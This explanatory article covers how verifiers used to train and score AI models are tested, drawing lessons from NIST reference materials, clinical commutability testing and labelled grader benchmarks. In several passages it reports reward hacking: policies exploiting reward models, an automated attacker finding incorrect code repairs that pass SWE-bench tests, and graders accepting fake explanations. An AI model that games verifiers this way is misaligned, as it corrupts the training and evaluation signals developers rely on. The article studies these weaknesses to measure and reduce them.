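# Testing the verifiers used in AI training: reference materials, proficiency testing and test oracles

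## What a verifier is and why it has to be tested

A verifier is any program, model or procedure that takes the output of an AI system and returns a verdict or a score. Developers use verifiers to train language models and to measure them. An answer checker compares a model's final number with an answer key, a test suite runs the code that a model wrote, and a second language model reads an essay and marks it. The verdict replaces a human judgement that would take too long to make. If it is wrong, training rewards the wrong behaviour or a benchmark gives the wrong score, often with no visible sign of the error. Testing a verifier means finding out how often its verdicts are wrong, and on what kinds of output.

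### The training loop

Verifiers matter most in reinforcement learning, a method in which a model becomes more likely to repeat actions that earn a reward. For language models, the reward used to come mainly from a reward model, a second model trained on people's preferences between answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open language models, replaced the reward model with a verification function for tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

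One round goes as follows. The model in training, known as the policy, receives a question and writes several different answers. The verifier scores each of them, usually 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The training algorithm then compares each score with the average of the group and adjusts the policy, so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used groups of 16 answers and gave answer *i*, with reward r_i, the weight

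A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the verifier accepts 4 answers out of 16. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. If it accepts all 16 or none, every score equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. The verifier's scores are the only information about correctness in the formula, so a wrong answer that the verifier accepts gets the same +1.73 as a right one.

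Training produces too many verdicts to check by hand. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, was trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, which makes about 5.3 million verdicts. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run, so a verifier does not have to be proven perfect to be useful. But this result does not show how wrong a verifier can be, or in which direction, and still be useful.

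### What each kind of verifier compares

The survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) groups verifiers by what they compare an output with. The grouping matters because a verifier can only catch errors that show up in its comparison. The survey is a preprint from October and has not been peer reviewed.

An answer checker extracts the final answer and tests whether it is equivalent to the one in the answer key by matching text, comparing numbers within a tolerance or using symbolic algebra. It does not check the reasoning, so a policy that reaches the right answer through a faulty argument earns full reward. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the designer wanted to reward.

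Unit tests run a program on prepared inputs and compare its outputs with the expected results, so they can only sample the program's behaviour. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains more generally that many checks test a condition that a correct answer must meet, so a failure is good evidence of an error, while a pass is much weaker evidence of correctness.

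Proof checkers such as Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, check every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic. This is the strictest check available, but it covers only the formal statement. If someone mistranslates the original problem into Lean, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Proof checkers, like other verifiers, therefore have a specification gap, which is the difference between what a verifier checks and what its designer wanted it to check.

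A reward model gives an output a score that reflects the preferences in its training data, without using an answer key. DeepSeek-AI used reward models for general requests, where no program can decide whether a reply is helpful. It did not use them for mathematics and code, because it had seen policies exploit them during long training.

The last kind is the grader, a language model instructed to judge an output. Some graders are given a reference answer, and others are given a rubric, a list of criteria such as "states the maximum dose". Graders given neither rely on what the model learned in training.

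Published error rates do not support the claim in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) that verifiers are exact in mathematics and code. The paper describes verifiers in other domains as proxies at an unmeasured distance from the real aim, so that a rising reward looks the same whether the policy is improving or cheating. That is a fair description of much current practice.

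### Two error rates and what they leave out

A verifier that says yes or no can be wrong in two ways. Its false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Youden's J, a measure that comes from medical diagnosis, combines them:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

J is the chance that the verifier accepts a correct output minus the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. When J is 0, the verdict gives no information about whether the output is correct, and when J is below 0, the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong output than a correct one.

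None of these numbers measures precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Precision also depends on how many of the outputs being checked are correct. Suppose a verifier with both error rates at 10% (J = 0.8) checks 1,000 answers, of which 300 are right, and then 1,000 answers from the same policy to harder questions, of which only 50 are right. Its precision would be about 79% on the first set and 32% on the second.

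| | 300 of 1,000 correct | 50 of 1,000 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 270 | 45 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 70 | 95 |
| All accepted answers | 340 | 140 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 79% | 32% |

The verifier is the same in both columns, but two thirds of the answers it rewards on the hard questions are wrong, because so many of the answers it checks there are wrong. A precision figure from one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to precision on another, and a developer who wants to apply a result to a different set needs the two error rates. Even these rates hold only for outputs that resemble the ones in the test.

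### Reliability and validity

A verifier is reliable if it gives the same verdict each time it checks the same output, and valid if that verdict is correct. Reliability is easy to measure, since running the verifier twice on the same output is enough, so people may overlook validity.

A grader that passes every answer is perfectly reliable, because it always gives the same answer the same verdict. But its false-negative rate is 0% and its false-positive rate is 100%, so its J is 0. Its raw agreement with the truth can still be high. If 900 of the 1,000 answers in a test set are correct, this grader is right 90% of the time.

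To train its reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek-AI had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, choose between two responses four times, shuffled which response came first, and averaged the four judgements. Shuffling and averaging cancel a preference for whichever response comes first. They would not remove a preference for confident prose, for example, because it would affect all four judgements. The company did address one such preference, for longer responses, by keeping the preferred and rejected responses comparable in length across the dataset. It could do so because it already suspected the problem. Repeating a judgement reveals only inconsistency, so finding a consistent mistake requires comparing the verifier's judgements with something outside the verifier.

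### How often current verifiers err

Gupta and Joshi draw on 58 studies and find that, broadly, rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while language-model graders err mostly by accepting wrong ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed measurements for answer checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, where they ran three widely used checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. The figures below are not strictly comparable because each study chose its own outputs and standard of truth.

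| Verifier and task | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rule-based answer checkers, mathematics | 7% to 14% on average | very few: about 99% or more of accepted answers were correct | Huang and colleagues |
| The same checkers, general science | 42% to 65% | very few: 98% or more of accepted answers were correct | Huang and colleagues |
| Original unit tests of MBPP, a set of short programming tasks | no figure | 15.3% of the programs that a longer test suite rejected | Gupta and Joshi |
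| A weak grader with medical rubrics | 6.8% | 10.3% | Gupta and Joshi |
| A weak grader with science rubrics | 4.4% | 19.8% | Gupta and Joshi |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% | Gupta and Joshi |

When answer checkers reject correct answers, it is mostly because they fail to recognise the same answer in a different form. In the study by Huang and colleagues, one checker rejected 45° when the answer key had π/4. Checkers reject a larger share of correct answers when the material is harder (the weakest of the three checkers missed 22% of correct answers on the hardest mathematics set) and when the model that wrote the answers is stronger. The second trend is a problem for training, because the policy is supposed to get stronger.

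The usual fault in unit tests is a gap in coverage. The 15.3% figure for MBPP overstates the problem, since only about half of those programs proved wrong on inspection. But ordinary programs don't probe the tests very hard. Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit by Rajan that sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker making repeated attempts found a repair that was known to be incorrect but passed the tests. That figure is the share of tasks with an exploitable gap, and doesn't measure how often an honest attempt passes despite being wrong.

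The reward model in the last row does not fit the pattern, and neither do the repair tests that Rajan studied, which language models wrote. Rajan found that 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution. The table supports Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on the family it belongs to.

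Graders need a closer look, because their published rates can mislead. The survey gives, for a language-model verifier on the MATH-500 problem set, 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. Those figures would make J about 0.50. They come from Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, whose appendix shows that both are shares of all 500 answers: the grader accepted 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 correct ones. The error rates proper divide the first number by the wrong answers only and the second by the correct answers only. If *W* of the 500 answers were wrong,

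J = 1 − 168/*W* − 81/(500 − *W*),

and no value of *W* lifts this above 0.04. On those answers the grader could barely tell right from wrong. One of the responses it accepted, to a problem whose answer is −50, was a string of empty answer boxes. The rule-based checker in the same comparison accepted no wrong answers and rejected 52 correct ones, among them 0.028672 where the key had 448/15625, which is the same number.

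Other graders do far better on ordinary answers but still fail badly on strange ones. Huang and colleagues tested a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, as a grader. Between 94% and 99% of the ordinary answers it accepted were correct, depending on the dataset. They then gave it deliberately bad answers built on 13 patterns, such as stray symbols, gibberish and text that merely resembles an explanation. It accepted the fake explanations 77.9% of the time. An error that recurs whenever the output has a certain property is systematic. Systematic false positives are more dangerous in training than random ones at the same rate, because a policy can learn to produce the property that triggers them.

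### The regress

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that a training run cannot, in general, reveal a bad verifier, because what the trainer observes during RLVR is not enough to detect the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The paper's correction needs additional information about correctness, which comes from audits. Somebody therefore has to test the verifier from outside the training run, which is itself difficult.

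A test of a verifier compares its verdicts with gold labels, which are verdicts that the tester treats as correct. These labels come from a judge, which can be a person, a committee or a stronger model. The judge can be wrong too, so it also needs testing, and that requires another set of labels.

The study by Huang and colleagues has this problem. Its gold labels for 8,000 answers came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. To justify trusting GPT-4o, they had two people label 1,000 answers independently and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and equals 1 when agreement is complete. The two people were classmates who volunteered and used the same written instructions as GPT-4o, and the justification for the labels ends there. Agreement that close makes careless labelling unlikely, but it cannot reveal a fault in the shared instructions or in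 the answer keys, which all three judges took as given. The rubric figures in the table have a similar limitation, because the weak grader was judged against a panel of frontier models.

Adding another judge to check the first leaves open whether the new judge can be trusted. Either the chain of checks ends in something people have grounds to trust other than another check of the same kind, or it has no end.

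Three older fields have faced this difficulty, and each built institutions to deal with it. In chemical metrology, the science of chemical measurement, a laboratory checks its instrument against a sample of known composition, but that composition also had to be measured with an instrument. In laboratory medicine, the same specimen goes to many laboratories, and each result is scored against an assigned value, which someone has to determine. Software testers need to know what a program should have printed before they can call its output wrong. They call the source of that knowledge a test oracle, and it can have bugs too.

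## How a certified reference material is made and used

A chemist checks a measuring method against a known sample, usually a certified reference material. The producer issues this material with an assigned property value, a stated uncertainty and a documented link to a higher standard. Before relying on it, a user needs to know how the producer arrived at the value and whether the material behaves in an instrument as ordinary samples do.

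The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sells certified reference materials as Standard Reference Materials (SRMs). *Metrological Tools for the Reference Materials and Reference Instruments* (Beauchamp, Camara and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rules NIST follows to make them.

### From candidate to certificate

SRM 968f is frozen human serum with certified concentrations of three fat-soluble vitamins, and laboratories use it to check their vitamin measurements. NIST made it because the previous issue, 968e, was selling about 300 units a year and had only about 16 months of stock left in November 2015 (*SRM 968f Fat-Soluble Vitamins in Human Serum*, 2016). A contractor prepared two sera and filled roughly 3,000 vials with each. A unit is one vial of each serum, so the batch was about ten years of sales. Each serum had to be uniform across all its vials and stay unchanged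 in a freezer for years.

Nobody measures every vial. The certified value applies to a customer's vial only if the vials are alike, and the usual homogeneity test takes vials from across the batch, measures each one several times and compares the variation between vials with the variation between repeats. With *n* repeats per vial,

u_hom² = (M_between − M_within) / *n*,

where M_within is the average variance of the repeats on one vial and M_between is *n* times the variance of the vial averages. If an analyst makes three repeats and finds M_between = 0.20 and M_within = 0.08, then u_hom² is 0.04 and the vials differ by a standard deviation of 0.20. The result holds only for portions of a certain size. Beauchamp and colleagues give the example of a sediment that is uniform enough for methods that use 500 mg at a time but perhaps not for methods limited to 5 mg, since a few metal-rich grains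 can dominate a small portion.

Stability is harder to test, because a producer cannot wait ten years before selling a material. NIST relies largely on data from older batches. Between 1998 and 2018, it sent sera from four issues of SRM 968 to laboratories as unknown samples and tracked the laboratories' consensus values for β-carotene, a compound related to vitamin A. It also uses this record as evidence of how stable other carotenoids in the same sera are, based partly on short-term studies and partly on scientific judgement.

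When readings of a reference material change, the cause may be the instrument rather than the material. NIST measured its oyster tissue, SRM 1566b, repeatedly over 19 years as a control for other work, and four results for aluminium and one for cobalt disagreed with the certified values. NIST blamed the measurements because the deviations were erratic, whereas spoiled tissue would more likely have drifted in one direction, and because elements with similar chemistry did not deviate together.

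To assign the vitamin values for SRM 968f, NIST combined results from its own liquid chromatography procedure, which separates the compounds in a sample before measuring them, with results from three interlaboratory studies of more than 20 participants each. The uncertainty of a certified value then has to cover the doubt left by each stage:

u_CRM² = u_char² + u_hom² + u_stab².

The first term on the right is the uncertainty of characterisation, which comes from the measurements that produced the value. The other terms come from the homogeneity and stability tests. Each *u* is a standard uncertainty, meaning an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. Suppose a material has an assigned value of 50.0 mg/kg and the three components are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.17 mg/kg. Their squares add up to about 0.16, so the combined standard uncertainty is about 0.4 mg/kg. NIST normally doubles this to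 give an interval of about 95% confidence, here 50.0 ± 0.8 mg/kg.

The formula can include only the errors that somebody has looked for. NIST's certificate for the serum, *Standard Reference Material 968f Fat-Soluble Vitamins in Frozen Human Serum* (2018), defines a certified value as one in which NIST has the highest confidence that "all known or suspected sources of bias" have been accounted for, so a bias that nobody suspects stays in the value. NIST publishes the work behind its certificates partly so that outsiders can look for errors it missed. *Certification of Standard Reference Material® 968f Fat-Soluble Vitamins* (Brown Thomas, Duewer and colleagues, 2017) documents the production, analytical methods and statistics.

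A certificate is also valid for a limited period, during which NIST expects the values to remain correct within their stated uncertainty. For most materials, NIST stops sales three months before the expiry date. If enough stock and demand remain, it tests the material again and may extend the date, but it does not notify customers who already own a unit. Recertification in the strict sense is rarer and applies to materials that NIST certifies one unit at a time, such as optical filters and gas cylinders, which customers can send back for remeasurement.

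A certified value sometimes needs correcting before it expires. Several years after NIST certified SRM 972a, another frozen serum, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) refined its vitamin D method, and its results for the serum began to fall slightly outside the certified range for one form of the vitamin. NIST combined the original values with newer measurements from both institutions and issued updated values.

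### Certification modes and the independence of methods

NIST has six regular ways of arriving at a certified value, which it calls certification modes, and it sometimes mixes them within one material.

| Source of the value | Example | Support for the value |
|---|---|---|
| One higher-order reference procedure at NIST, among the best available for the purpose | Vitamin D compounds in frozen serum, SRM 2973 | Independent confirmation, here a study in which laboratories measured the serum blind |
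| Two or more independent reference procedures at NIST | Sodium in frozen serum, by light emission from a hot plasma and by an electrode | Agreement between the procedures |
| One NIST procedure plus expert collaborators or an interlaboratory study | Vitamins in SRM 968f | Agreement with outside laboratories |
| Transfer from an existing standard | Low-alloy steel SRM 1761a, measured against SRM 1761 | Close similarity between the old and new materials |
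| An operational definition | Rockwell hardness of a steel block | Correct use of the defining procedure |
| International convention | Antarctic water that fixes one end of a scale for hydrogen isotopes | None needed: the value is exact by agreement |

The first three modes all require results from sources with different weaknesses. Suppose two methods share an extraction step that leaves 5% of a vitamin behind in the sample. Their results will agree closely, but both will be 5% too low. Repeating the measurements would only make the wrong value look more precise. The GPT-4o labels in the study by Huang and colleagues had the same weakness, because the human judges who confirmed them worked from the same instructions and answer keys.

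Beauchamp and colleagues think that two measurement methods seldom need completely different physical principles to be independent enough, and that it is often enough to vary the steps most likely to go wrong. For a simple solution, using two different chromatographic columns may be enough to rule out a hidden contaminant. For tissue or soil, the critical step may be extraction, and changing only the detector would do little to check it. When NIST certifies a value from two of its own procedures, it adds a component to the uncertainty for any persistent difference between them.

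NIST certified SRM 1877, a beryllium oxide powder, using partly independent analyses. The powder is toxic and NIST had no permission to handle it, so outside laboratories dissolved it, each with its own protocol, and sent the solutions to NIST. The results for four solutions agreed within 0.074%, which is strong evidence against an error in dissolving the powder. This agreement is only weak evidence against an error in the final measurement, because NIST measured all four solutions with the same procedure. Confidence in that step depends on what chemists already knew about the procedure. But Beauchamp and colleagues call it unrealistically trusting to believe that some methods always give true results, since a laboratory can use a good method badly.

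An operationally defined measurand is a quantity that exists only as the result of a stated procedure. The Rockwell hardness of steel, for example, is whatever the standard indentation test gives. A laboratory can still perform the test incorrectly, and it can compare its results only with others from the same procedure. Such a quantity can mislead when people use it as a stand-in for something else. The Kjeldahl method measures nitrogen, which food chemists traditionally convert into an amount of protein, so nitrogen from any other source is counted as protein too. Matching the certified value, even perfectly, does not close this specification gap between nitrogen and protein.

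NIST certifies a value only when its staff believe that the measurand is properly defined, the material is homogeneous and stable, and the value is accurate, traceable to a higher standard and well documented. If the definition, homogeneity or stability is in doubt, NIST gives no value. If those three are sound but accuracy, traceability or documentation falls short, it may give a non-certified value.

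In one older certificate, for a material valid until April 2002, NIST did not certify a group of concentrations because no independent technique had confirmed them, or because it had done few or no analyses itself. A non-certified value may come with an uncertainty, but it describes the known scatter, and NIST's rules forbid any suggestion that the true value lies within that range. Laboratories can still use the material to check whether their methods agree with one another or remain steady over time, but they should not use it to decide which method is right. A non-certified value also needs fuller documentation because its meaning depends on how NIST obtained it, whereas any valid method should reproduce a method-independent certified value.

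### Checking a method for bias

With a certified value in hand, a laboratory can test its method by measuring the material as if it were an unknown sample. A difference from the certified value is evidence of bias if

|x_lab − x_CRM| > 2 × √(u_lab² + u_CRM²).

The material above has a certified value of 50.0 mg/kg with a standard uncertainty of 0.4. Suppose a laboratory measures it repeatedly and gets a mean of 51.5 with a standard uncertainty of 0.6. The difference is 1.5, and the combined standard uncertainty is √(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.72. Because the difference is slightly more than twice the combined uncertainty, or 1.44, the laboratory should conclude that its method gives results that are too high. However, about one unbiased method in twenty would fail such a check by chance.

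Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because an imprecise method can pass despite a bias that a more precise method would detect. If the same laboratory had been less precise, with a standard uncertainty of 1.0, the limit would have been 2.15 and the same difference of 1.5 would have passed.

Beauchamp and colleagues work through an idealised check of a vitamin D method. The serum has a certified value of 3.06 ± 0.11 ng/g, and the method gives 3.06 ± 0.24 ng/g, with both intervals at about 95% confidence. They take the matching values as evidence that the method is valid. By the formula above, a difference of up to 0.26 ng/g, almost 9% of the certified value, would also have passed. Whether that is good enough depends on how large an error the people using the results can tolerate.

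A laboratory must not check a method with the same material it used to calibrate that method. Calibration adjusts a method until it returns the right values for certain samples, so measuring those samples again shows only that the instrument is steady and the calculations work. In NIST's vitamin D example, the laboratory calibrates with a separate solution, SRM 2971, and uses the serum for the check. When only one suitable material exists, the laboratory has to choose between the two uses or find another way to calibrate.

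### Commutability

A reference sample is rarely identical to the samples a laboratory measures every day. Producers freeze it, dilute it, pool it from many donors or add substances to it, and any of these steps can change how an instrument responds to it. A material is commutable if the response does not change or the change is too small to matter. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, explain that the same amount of the substance then produces the same measurement response in the reference material as in routine samples.

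Suppose two methods, A and B, both measure patients' samples correctly. Processing a reference sample weakens its signal in method B but not in method A. The certified value is correct, but method B gives a result 20% below it. B's manufacturer assumes that the method is biased and raises all its results by 25%.

| | Method A | Method B | Method B after calibration on the reference sample |
|---|---|---|---|
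| Reference sample, certified value 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Patient's sample, true value 100 | 100 | 100 | 125 |

Method B now passes any check against this reference sample, but its results for every patient are 25% too high. The certified value was correct throughout, so more careful certification would not have prevented the error.

Errors of this kind can be very large. *Commutability of Possible External Quality Assessment Materials for Cardiac Troponin Measurement* compared several materials across assays for troponin I, a protein that doctors measure to detect heart damage. Pools of patient serum were commutable for all the assays. The processed control materials that a quality programme had been sending to laboratories were not commutable for any, with biases from −83% to 944%. Preparations made from a NIST reference material were commutable for two of the six pairs of assays.

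Beauchamp and colleagues point out that commutability depends on the combination of material and methods, so no producer can make a material that is commutable for every method. This makes the NIST result less surprising. NIST designs its serum and tissue materials to work with reference procedures, which are relatively insensitive to the rest of the sample. It leaves the developers and users of routine methods to check whether a material suits those methods.

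The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) set up a working group to standardise how they do so. Miller, Schimmel and colleagues (2017), in *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 1*, cover the design of the experiment, and Nilsson, Budd and colleagues (2017), in *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 2*, give the main statistical test. Two methods each measure a set of patients' samples, usually at least 30, and the candidate reference material. Each measures every sample at least twice, and preferably three times, in a single run, and measures the reference material at five or more points during the run in case the instrument drifts. The analyst then calculates

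d_RM = (difference between the methods on the reference material) − (their average difference on patients' samples at the same concentration).

Before the experiment, the investigators choose a limit C, the largest value of d_RM that would be harmless for medical decisions. If the whole uncertainty interval around d_RM lies between −C and +C, the material is commutable for that pair of methods. If the whole interval lies outside that range, the material is not commutable. If the interval crosses a limit, the test is inconclusive. The uncertainty should be no more than half of C, or too many tests will be inconclusive.

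In an illustration by Miller and colleagues, one method gives results on patients' samples that are on average 18% higher than the other's. If we assume a C of 6% and an uncertainty of 3%, a reference material on which the methods differ by 20% has a d_RM of 2%, with an interval from −1% to 5%, and is commutable. If they differ by 23%, the interval runs from 2% to 8% and the test is inconclusive. If the methods agree perfectly on the material, d_RM is −18% and the material is not commutable. The methods should differ on the reference material as they do on patients' samples, so perfect agreement can be a sign that the material is unlike a patient's sample.

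The working group's method replaced a test of whether the reference material fell within the statistical scatter of the patients' samples. That test favoured imprecise methods, because a wide scatter makes a material easier to accept. The choice of test can change the verdict. *Comparability of thyroid-stimulating hormone immunoassays using fresh frozen human sera* reports that the same control materials were commutable for three of seven pairs of assays under a guideline from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, and for five of seven under the IFCC method. A certificate that calls a material commutable is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the methods and the criterion.

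Strictly, even a clear pass covers only the methods and reagent batches in the experiment, and laboratories assume that later batches will behave the same way. The working group also recommends leaving out patients' samples that contain known interfering substances. This is reasonable for judging whether a material resembles typical samples, but it means that a pass provides no assurance about an unusual patient's sample.

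A material intended as a calibrator can be tested more directly, by checking whether calibrating different methods on it makes them give equivalent results for patients' samples. *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 3* (Budd, Weykamp and colleagues, 2018) uses this criterion. *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability* includes a comparison of this sort for soluble transferrin receptor, a protein in blood. Before calibration, the spread between methods on individual patients' samples ranged from 1.6 to 8.1 mg/L. After manufacturers calibrated on the World Health Organization's material, which had passed the commutability test for all six methods in the study, the spread ranged from 0.5 to 2.0 mg/L.

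*IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Correction of Bias Caused by Noncommutability* (Miller, Budd and colleagues, 2020) describes how a material that fails for one method may still be usable with a correction. The manufacturer runs a larger version of the commutability experiment to estimate the bias, then adds a calibration step that cancels it. In the example above, method B's response to the reference sample is 80% of its response to a patient's sample with the same content. The manufacturer therefore multiplies the certified value of 100 by 0.80 and calibrates B as though the sample contained 80, which keeps patients' results correct. The correction adds its own uncertainty. If the certified value is uncertain by 1% and the factor by 2%, the corrected value is uncertain by √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2%.

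Mackay and Miller (2020), in a podcast with the same title, explain the conditions for this correction. It applies to one material with one method, and only that method's manufacturer can make it, because nobody else knows the internal steps of the calibration. The bias must also stay constant, so the manufacturer has to recheck it periodically. A change in the reagents or the material can make the old factor wrong. The factor also depends on the comparison method. For the similar task of adding a new method to an old assessment, Miller, Deprez and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating commutability of an existing certified reference material*, require a comparison method that responds to the same substance and for which the material had already shown negligible bias. Beauchamp and colleagues would rather a laboratory remove the cause of a bias than correct for it with selected materials,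 because every correction adds assumptions, but a manufacturer may have no better material to use.

### Identity and yes-or-no properties

The properties discussed so far are quantities. Others are categories, such as the species of a plant, the sequence of a piece of DNA, or whether a cigarette goes out before burning its full length (NIST sells a standard cigarette for this property). Metrologists call these nominal properties. When a verifier returns only yes or no, the correctness of an AI system's answer is also a nominal property.

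The formulas above do not apply directly to qualitative properties such as species names, which have no mean or standard deviation. ISO's *Reference materials* (ISO 33405, 2024) provides methods for assessing homogeneity and stability and for assigning values and uncertainties. For qualitative properties, it offers only a short introduction to characterisation and brief advice on sampling for homogeneity tests. Its scope excludes statistical methods for assessing the homogeneity and stability of materials with such properties. A companion standard, ISO 33406, covers their production in more detail.

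Simple statistics can fill part of this gap. If an analyst examines 60 units drawn at random from a large batch and finds that all have the right identity, the analyst can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the batch has the wrong identity. This assumes that the examination makes no mistakes, which is harder to establish.

International definitions allow a producer to express the uncertainty of a nominal property as a probability or a level of confidence. For chemical and biological identity, NIST uses three levels. "Highest Confidence" means there is enough evidence and no unresolved ambiguity or contradiction. "Confident" means some ambiguities remain that experts can explain but not fully resolve. "No confidence" means the evidence is not enough to trust the identification. NIST certifies an identity only at the highest level. Experts in the field decide how much evidence is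 enough, and Beauchamp and colleagues state that this decision is a judgement, not a calculation of probability.

The certification of *Ginkgo biloba* leaves, SRM 3246, shows what the judgement involves. NIST had no plant taxonomists, so a credentialed specialist confirmed the identity of the leaves from their form. Analysts then checked the identification by comparing two stretches of DNA from the material with those of several reference specimens of ginkgo and of close relatives. The DNA had to match that of ginkgo and differ from that of the relatives. The relatives were included because a stretch of DNA they share with ginkgo would match even if the leaves came from one of them. The analysts also looked for DNA from common botanical contaminants.

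For SRM 2374, a library of 96 DNA sequences, NIST sequenced both strands of each molecule in replicate samples, and two analysts evaluated the data independently. Where results conflicted, NIST resolved the conflict by sequencing on two other platforms. New experiments could expose faults in the original data that a third analyst might have repeated.

Both procedures give good reasons to believe the assigned identity, but "Highest Confidence" cannot be converted into an error rate. A laboratory whose result differs from a certified concentration can use the stated uncertainties to judge whether the difference is too large to be chance. A certified identity comes with no such figures, so a laboratory that gets a different result must re-examine the evidence to find out whether its own method or the certificate is wrong.

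## Labelled test sets as reference materials for graders

Researchers usually check a grader on a labelled test set, a fixed collection of outputs, each with a gold label, and count how often the grader disagrees with the labels. Such a set serves the same purpose as a certified reference material for a chemical method. But few test sets state an uncertainty for their labels, so a developer whose grader disagrees with a gold label needs to know where the label came from.

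### Where the gold labels come from

The first widely used test set for reward models, *RewardBench* (2024), has about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model passes an item if it gives the better response the higher score. Many of the pairs came from existing chat benchmarks, and according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), people checked the preference labels by hand. Other pairs, such as a working program and a buggy one, needed less judgement to label.

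*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. Most items have one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that real users had asked chatbots. Each of the six domains uses a different labelling procedure.

| Domain | Items | Source of the label | Human check | Score of the top model |
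|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 475 | Two language models, which had to agree | Spot checks | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 160 | A program | Every item | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among answers | Every item | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o with rubrics | Every item | 96.7 |
| Staying on topic | 495 | Construction: the wrong responses answer an altered prompt | The method, not each item | 98.4 |
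| Several equally good answers | 102 | Written for the purpose | Every item | 81.2 |

The top model in that 2025 comparison was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a small reward model that averaged 84.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model used as a grader, averaged 79.5, although it did better in mathematics.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) takes its labels from answer keys. The researchers had GPT-4o attempt difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding several times, and kept only those it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Each of the 350 items pairs a right attempt with a wrong one. They reasoned that a model that cannot answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right and wrong answers apart. Using a single model also keeps the style of the two responses similar. The automatic checkers had rejected some correct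 answers over formatting, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini check the verdicts and dropped any response on which the two disagreed.

In 2024, GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance on these pairs. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that by spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right response 96.4% of the time. That paper used an easier scoring rule than Tan and colleagues, who show each pair in both orders and fail a grader that contradicts itself. But GPT-4o scored only 66.7% under the easier rule, so the rule does not account for most of the difference.

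*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a grader can tell if a response matches a reference answer. The questions came from 41 public sources, and 22 models answered them. At least two human annotators labelled each response independently, and a third person decided when they disagreed. The final set has 2,000 responses, half of them correct. The best grader, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, gave the right verdict on 95.85% of them.

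To build a harder version, Yan and colleagues searched about 1.45 million responses for ones on which five strong models split three to two. Human annotators labelled 2,000 of these, and 1,000 went into the test. The best score dropped to 87.9%. Only 291 of the 1,000 responses are correct, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 70.9%, barely below GPT-4o's 72.6%. The selection also handicaps the five models used for it, because at most three of them can have been right about any item, which limits their average to 60% however good they are. Their published average is 61%, presumably because some verdicts changed when the models ran again.

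*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used models for most of its labelling. Each of its 3,486 items tests whether a grader can tell if a response meets one criterion of a rubric. Four models first judged all the criteria in a rubric at once, and Pan and colleagues discarded the criteria on which all four agreed. The same models then judged each remaining criterion separately, and their unanimous verdicts became the gold labels of an easy set. Two further models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the arguments about the rest. If these two agreed, their verdict became the item's gold label in a hard set. If they disagreed, the item was discarded.

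The best grader on the hard set was o3, which had helped to write the labels. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct outputs it accepts and the share of wrong outputs it rejects, was 84.8%. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so this is a Youden's J of about 0.70. GPT-4o scored 56.0%, a J of 0.12. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0% and had no part in the labelling, so o3's advantage from helping to write the labels may be small. DeepSeek-R1, which also helped to write them, scored 73.6%.

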